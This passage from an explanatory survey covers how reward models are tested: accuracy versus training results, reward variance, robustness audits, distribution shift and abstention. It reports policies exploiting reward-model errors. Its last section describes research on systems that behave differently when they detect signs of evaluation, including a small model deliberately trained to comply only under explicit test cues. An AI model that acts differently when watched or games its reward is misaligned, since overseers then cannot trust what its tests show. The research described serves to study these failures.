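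Accuracy was a weaker predictor of training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models led to weaker results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on the preferences. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different base model than the language model, or had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good training requires an accurate reward model but that accuracy is not enough.

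*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a more striking case. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The judges had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on the first, 87.9% and 88.5% on the second, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the third. Each judge was then used to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

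To find out why, they used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. In one example, someone is upset about a failed presentation. A judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply to the cold one, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies. When RRM-32B picked the right response, its reasoning didn't match the reference explanation 59%, 37% and 62% of the time on the three benchmarks. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 40%, 20% and 37%.

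Across all the judges Lai and colleagues trained with, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The share of cases in which a judge was right and had sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The second correlation may be too high, because there were only a handful of judges and some had been trained specifically to give sound reasons.

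The first correlation may be too low because the judges' accuracies spanned a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. On one benchmark, they all lay between about 73% and 76%. Malik and colleagues' 113 models varied much more in accuracy. Together, the two studies suggest that accuracy is useful for weeding out poor reward models but doesn't help much in choosing among decent ones.

### Accuracy and reward variance

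Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor one to train on. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two outputs drawn at random from the policy.

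Suppose a reward model scores every response the policy is likely to write between 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order, and gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes. The model is perfectly accurate, but switching from one likely response to a better one raises the reward by at most 0.01, so each training step changes the policy very little. Rescaling the rewards to a standard range doesn't help, because the gap between the gibberish and the likely responses takes up most of the range.

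Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow to train on while a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The inaccurate reward is fast because it gives a very high score to one good output.

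An experiment tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward. Five reward models trained in the ordinary way ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. A sixth compressed the true rewards without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but its rewards had the lowest variance. Training the policy on the sixth raised the true reward much more slowly than training it on the less accurate models.

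After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative sign is weak evidence, because there were only six reward models and one of them was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. Razin and colleagues found that, with enough training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off and sometimes fell as the policy began to exploit the model's errors. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. In best-of-N sampling, too, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its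 scores are.

Low variance is the milder problem for safety, because a policy that learns slowly wastes computing time, while one that quickly learns to exploit an error can do real damage.

### Testing for a particular weakness

A tester can check directly whether a reward model responds to superficial features. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs in which one response is known to be better and measures the reward model's confidence in the better one. It then alters the pairs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better and measures the confidence again. Five of the ten alterations change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding formatting or translating the text.

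Zang and colleagues use a permutation test to decide whether a drop in confidence could be due to chance. If an alteration makes no systematic difference, each pair's confidence is as likely to rise as to fall. They therefore flip the signs of the observed changes at random many times and count how often the result is at least as bad as the real one. If this almost never happens, the drop is statistically significant. Because ten tests per model would produce some false alarms, they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses they report.

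They applied the method to 26 popular reward models. On chat prompts, by their count, 21 failed to hold up under both kinds of alteration. Translating the responses caused a significant drop in 22 models. The models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat or safety.

One of the 26, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models on RewardBench 2, but six of the ten alterations significantly lowered its confidence. A drop in confidence doesn't necessarily change which response the model prefers, so the two results are compatible.

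Zang and colleagues also checked whether the weaknesses carry over to training. They took five reward models that had shown few signs of weakness in the audit and five that had shown many, and used each to train two policies, one on ordinary prompts and one on altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The weaker the reward model had looked in the audit, the more often the policy trained on altered data lost to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

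That is good evidence that the audit finds something real, but the correlation probably overstates the strength of the link. It covers only ten reward models, and leaving out the middling ones tends to inflate a correlation. The audit and the training also used the same set of chat prompts. Because each policy competed only against its own counterpart, the results show how well a reward model's training withstands alterations, not which reward model produces the best policy.

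A significant drop under an alteration is evidence of a fault, but the absence of one does not certify that a model is sound. Four of the 26 models showed no significant drop under any of the ten alterations, and they may still have weaknesses that were too small for the test to detect or that none of the alterations would trigger.

### Testing the trained policy

Part of the problem is testing a reward model on outputs the policy doesn't write. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the outputs came from a standard dataset, but only 59% when they came from the policy. A developer can get a more relevant figure by drawing test pairs from the policy, but that figure goes out of date as training changes the policy.

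After training, the owner can freeze the policy and test it directly by drawing fresh prompts and asking people to judge its responses. The policy is now fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality and the 3/n rule apply to it as they did to the reward model. If people find nothing wrong with 3,000 responses, the rate of bad responses to such prompts is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever errors the reward model contains.

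This works only if people can recognise a bad response, which is harder when the policy has learned to write responses that look good. It also takes a new set of judgements for every version of the policy. An owner who tests many versions and releases the best one has the selection problem again. Even a rate just under 0.1% means nearly 1,000 bad responses per million.

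## When deployment differs from the test environments

A test result can stop applying even if nobody changes the robot or retrains its policy. The owner may move house, or customers may start asking about a new product. Researchers call this difference between tested and later situations distribution shift. Statistical guarantees, including the PAC-Bayes certificates in Section 7, cover only situations drawn from the same source as their examples. The exact proof for linear rewards also covers only the environments whose inequalities the tester checked.

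### A second map

The delivery robot with weights (−1, −3) passes the tests at the bridge, the barn and the mill. On a second map it comes to an orchard, where route a has five stretches of road, (5, 0), and route b has one of road and one of grass, (1, 1). The human's weights are (−1, −5), so the human values route a at −5 and route b at −6 and takes route a. The robot values the routes at −5 and −4, so it takes route b.

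The earlier proof was correct. On the first map, no shortcut saved more than two stretches of road for each stretch of grass, so any robot whose penalty for grass was more than twice its penalty for road behaved well. The orchard shortcut saves four, so a robot whose grass penalty is between two and four times its road penalty would behave well on the first map but cut across the grass at the orchard.

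If the tester knows which maps the robot will work on, Brown and colleagues suggest intersecting the aligned reward polytopes, which means keeping only the weights that pass on every map. To do this, the tester stacks the rows from all the maps into one matrix. On the orchard's row, (4, −1), the robot scores −4 + 3 = −1 and fails.

The combined test can be as short as the old one. The bridge's row, (2, −1), is two-thirds of the barn's row plus one-third of the orchard's, so the tester can delete it and keep only the barn's and the orchard's. The human's weights satisfy every row, so the intersection is never empty. The main drawback is the computation needed to find the human's best policy for each map.

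Each new map can only shrink the set of weights that pass. With the road weight fixed at −1, the first map allows any grass penalty above 2, and the orchard raises that limit to 4. Suppose the human takes a shortcut on a third map that saves six stretches of road for one of grass. The robot's grass penalty must then also be below 6. If the robot could face every possible trade-off between road and grass, only a penalty of exactly 5 would pass. Verification would then lose the tolerance for harmless differences that made it easier than learning. The two-environment theorem in Section 3 also covers infinitely many environments, but only if the tester controls where every action leads.

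### Features that never vary in the test

Suppose the human also gives mud a weight of −20, and none of the tested maps has any mud. Every row then has a zero in the mud column, so a robot that gives mud a weight of +100 can still pass. Reward queries have the same limitation, because they reveal only the part of the weights that affects rewards on the tested maps, and the rest may matter on a new map.

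A feature can also be present throughout the test and stay unchecked. If every route goes through exactly one gate, the gates cancel when the tester subtracts one route's counts from another's. If all the grass is wet, the tester can learn only the sum of the robot's weights for grass and water. A robot whose reward function penalizes water but not grass will pass the test, then walk across dry lawns once deployed.

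In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe a self-driving car that learns its reward from data collected in one location and then drives in areas with different characteristics. The data may cover only some of the states the car will meet, and may contain accidental correlations between features. More data from the same source may not help, they write. The car is an example, not an experiment, but the linear case shows why they are right, since the tram column would stay zero however many drives were added from a town without trams.

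### Measuring what the test covered

For a linear reward, the tester can calculate how well a test covers a new situation. Suppose the robot's answers to reward queries contain independent random errors with standard deviation σ. The tester can still estimate the weights by linear regression, as Brown and colleagues note. If the queried states have features φ₁, …, φₙ, let

Σ = φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ.

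The estimated weights then have covariance σ²Σ⁻¹, and the predicted reward of a new state with features φ has a standard error of

σ√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The formula also works for a comparison between two routes, with φ as the difference between their feature counts.

Suppose the tester asks the delivery robot about 100 stretches of road and 4 of grass, and σ is 0.5. Σ is then diagonal, with entries 100 and 4. For the orchard's difference, (4, −1), φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 16/100 + 1/4 = 0.41, so the standard error is about 0.32. The robot's true score there is −1, about three standard errors below zero, so the tester would almost certainly discover the fault without visiting the orchard.

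Linear rewards allow extrapolation because this error grows only in proportion to the distance from the tested states. The formula is also useful for choosing the next questions. Twelve more questions about grass would lower the standard error at the orchard from 0.32 to 0.24, while twelve more about road would lower it only to 0.31.

If no query involves mud, Σ has a zero on its diagonal and no inverse, so the test doesn't limit the error on muddy routes. The tester can see this from the features alone, before asking the robot anything. But the check covers only the features on the tester's list. A tester whose feature was "rug" would think the queries covered the red rug in Section 4 well, even though the robot was responding to whiteness.

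### Why neural networks have no such formula

Two neural networks can agree at every tested state and still differ elsewhere (Section 5), so agreement at the tested states alone does not limit how large the error can be at a new state.

*Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which several networks were trained on 100 noisy points from the curve y = x + 0.2x². Within the range of the training data, the networks nearly matched the curve and one another. Outside it they diverged widely, and their behaviour depended on the choice of activation function. Extending each network's predictions in a straight line from the edge of the range came closer to the true curve than the network's own predictions did. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which standard models' errors also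 became extremely large far from the training range.

A tester could train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This is useful but can't replace the formula, because the networks may all have learned the same wrong feature, such as whiteness instead of "rug".

Networks extrapolate better if someone supplies the right features. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) describes networks that predict how objects move under gravity but did poorly on masses and distances outside the training range. When the inputs included a term for the gravitational pull between each pair of objects, the networks had only a linear function left to learn, and they extrapolated better. The term added no information, but someone had to know the law of gravity to write it.

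Many reward models end in a linear layer, so a tester could use that layer's inputs as φ and compute the same formula. The result would measure only uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It wouldn't show whether the earlier layers still respond to the right things in a new setting.

### A bound for changed inputs

Learning theory does have a general bound on the error after a shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents the version that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the first of two responses is better. For a class H, the discrepancy D measures how differently two members can disagree in the test and in use:

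D = the maximum, over all h and h′ in H, of |P_test(h ≠ h′) − P_use(h ≠ h′)|.

Then every h in H satisfies

error in use ≤ error in the test + D + λ,

where λ is the smallest total of the two errors that any one member of H can achieve. If the test error is 3%, D is 5% and λ is 2%, the error in use is at most 10%.

The proof compares h with h*, the member that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in use than in the test, and in the test they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

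A tester can estimate D without new labels. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the usual method is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If a suitable classifier can't separate them, D is small.

D cannot shrink as the class grows, because the maximum covers more pairs. Suppose a robot judges whether a room is warm enough, and the tester uses 100 temperatures, one at every even tenth of a degree. In use, the robot meets the 100 odd tenths in between. If every rule in the class is a cut-off, two rules disagree only between their cut-offs. The numbers of even and odd tenths in that interval differ by at most one, so D is at most 0.01. If the class contains every possible yes-or-no rule, it includes two rules that agree on all the even tenths and disagree on all the odd ones. D is then 1, and the robot could be wrong every time without violating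 the bound.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) makes the same point about a closely related measure. The richer the class, the better the measure can separate two sources. At the limit, it becomes the total variation distance, which compares the sources directly and does not depend on the class. A neural network large enough to fit any labels on these 200 temperatures is at that limit.

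*Transferability in Deep Learning* also describes a tighter measure, which compares only a single fixed classifier with the other members of the class. This doesn't help with the temperatures, because a rich class still contains a rule that differs from the fixed one only at the odd tenths. In practice, a network trained on the even tenths would probably do well on the odd ones, but the bound can't guarantee this because it has to allow for every rule the network could have learned.

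The other term, λ, is zero if the same correct rule applies in both settings and belongs to the class, as *Generalization Bounds for Representative Domain Adaptation* (2014) notes. But unlabelled data can't reveal whether the rule has changed. Suppose an owner changes their mind about 20% of household situations while the situations stay the same. D is zero, but every candidate must be wrong about those situations either before or after the change, so λ is at least 20%. Changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling rule also need different remedies, and a bound in Tian's course slides, *Lecture 2* (2024), has a separate term for each.

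### New wording and new subjects

Theory guarantees little here, so researchers measure how reward models behave under particular shifts. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to a language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one uses the probability the language model assigns to the response, relative to the probability it assigned before training.

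They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and training objective. One set of reward models was trained on general chat and another on maths. The table shows how often the reward models ranked a better response above a worse one, averaged over the six language models and three training runs.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
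|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test set, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths rows show how little a held-out test can reveal about performance after a shift. The two kinds of model had almost the same accuracy on held-out examples, but on maths problems from another benchmark, one was nearly perfect and the other was close to chance. On chat and code, both were close to chance.

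Razin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at a single training step. For an explicit model with fixed representations, raising the score of one response also raises the scores of responses with similar representations, even if they use different words. For an implicit model, the effect on other responses depends on the particular tokens, and the step can lower the score of a response that means the same thing. In a small experiment, they trained models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, then tested them on paraphrased responses. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would get about 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preference when the wording changed.

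Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones when trained on chat data and tested on maths and code, so explicit models aren't always the safer choice. Razin and colleagues don't establish why the implicit models did better.

### Reweighting and fresh labels

If only the mix of cases has changed, the tester can correct for it by reweighting the old test data. Suppose 10% of 2,000 test pairs involve the rug, and a reward model is wrong about 20% of those and 1% of the others. Its test error is 2.9%. In a home where half of all pairs involve the rug, the error would be 10.5%. The tester can calculate this without new labels by giving each rug pair a weight of 5 and every other pair a weight of 5/9.

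Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 pairs. By a standard formula, the 2,000 weighted pairs contain about as much information as 720 unweighted ones. If the test had no rug pairs, no weighting could make up for their absence.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured these drawbacks for systems that sort customer requests by intent. Each system answers only when a confidence score is high enough, and a statistical certificate requires at least 90% of its answers to be correct. They used five trained models with 30 repetitions each. Some requests were out of scope, meaning no listed intent fitted them.

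Raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% reduced the old threshold's precision, the share of its answers that were correct, to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact frequencies restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier estimated the frequencies, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

They also simulated a change in the correct outcomes by turning some confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't correct for this because the requests stay the same. With 5% of outcomes changed, certifying again on fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, and the system answered about half of all requests. With 10% changed, the system could not be certified and answered no requests.

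A tester who wants a separate certificate for each setting may need many fresh labels. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10% and the true rate is 5%. Priye and colleagues calculate that a single certificate needs 179 labeled examples to have an 80% chance of success, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a system that misses the target. Certifying 50 towns separately with the same overall confidence takes 450 examples per town, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate is 9%, each town needs 13,407 examples, because the tester has to distinguish 9% from 10%.

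The owner also has to notice the change. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

### Abstaining when the input looks unfamiliar

A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that assign a probability to each option on a fixed list. Developers use such models as cheap judges, among other things. The study's ten shifted environments included new subjects, changed label frequencies, requests that no option covered and reworded options.

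They set each system's threshold on calibration data so that, with 90% confidence, at most 10% of its answers would be wrong. This guarantee doesn't extend to unseen shifts, so they counted how many of 27 tests had an error rate above 10%. The tests covered nine of the environments, with three training runs each.

| Method | Tests above 10% error, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Tests above 10% error, 4-billion-parameter model |
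|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest probability | 15 | 5 |
| Threshold on a learned uncertainty score | 5 | 3 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 9 |

Conformal prediction sets are lists of plausible options, and here the system answered only when the list had one option. The method guarantees how often the list contains the correct option, not how often the system's answers are correct, so its high counts aren't surprising. The learned score did best, but the smaller model answered only 38% of the shifted inputs with it, and the larger model 56%. The 27 tests share many items, so small differences between the counts mean little.

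Stricter targets can make a certificate uninformative. With a limit of 5% and thresholds set on ordinary data alone, the systems made almost no errors because they answered almost nothing.

Abstention also fails if the model is confidently wrong. On a set of banking requests and a set of financial news items, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some questions, leaving only wrong answers. With the learned score, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%.

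Some shifts are hard to detect from individual inputs. When the frequencies of the correct labels changed, detectors based on confidence or internal representations caught at most 1% of cases, because each input still looked normal. A test that compared the frequencies of the predicted labels with their usual values caught 95% of the strongest changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one. It needed about 36 inputs, and raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams.

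After training the models further on the new kinds of data, Saeed and colleagues certified new thresholds using 160 labelled items of each kind. This worked well for requests that might be out of scope, where the larger model answered 67% of them with an error rate of 3.5%. But neither model answered any banking requests. On financial news, the larger model answered 7.3% of items and was wrong on 27% of those. These results come from one training run per model, but they suggest that 160 labels are too few to rely on.

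### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

All these remedies assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that can respond to clues about whether they are being tested, such as the style of a prompt. A finite behavioural test may then fail to distinguish an aligned system from one with different aims (Section 2).

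Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that two such systems exist and behave identically throughout the test, so its practical importance depends on whether real systems can detect the clues. Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less information the clues contain about whether a test is under way, the less the system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. If the only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Realistic tests are therefore worth the extra effort, even if they aren't perfectly realistic.

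A system can pass a test and then behave dangerously in deployment even if it doesn't know that it is being tested. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a robot has to cross a bridge over lava, and every bridge in the test has blue guardrails. One robot needs the guardrails to find its way. Another takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees no guardrails. Both can pass the test, as can a robot that always avoids the lava, but both become dangerous when half of the real bridges have no guardrails.

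Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how often the behaviour arises by accident, because the model was deliberately trained to produce it.
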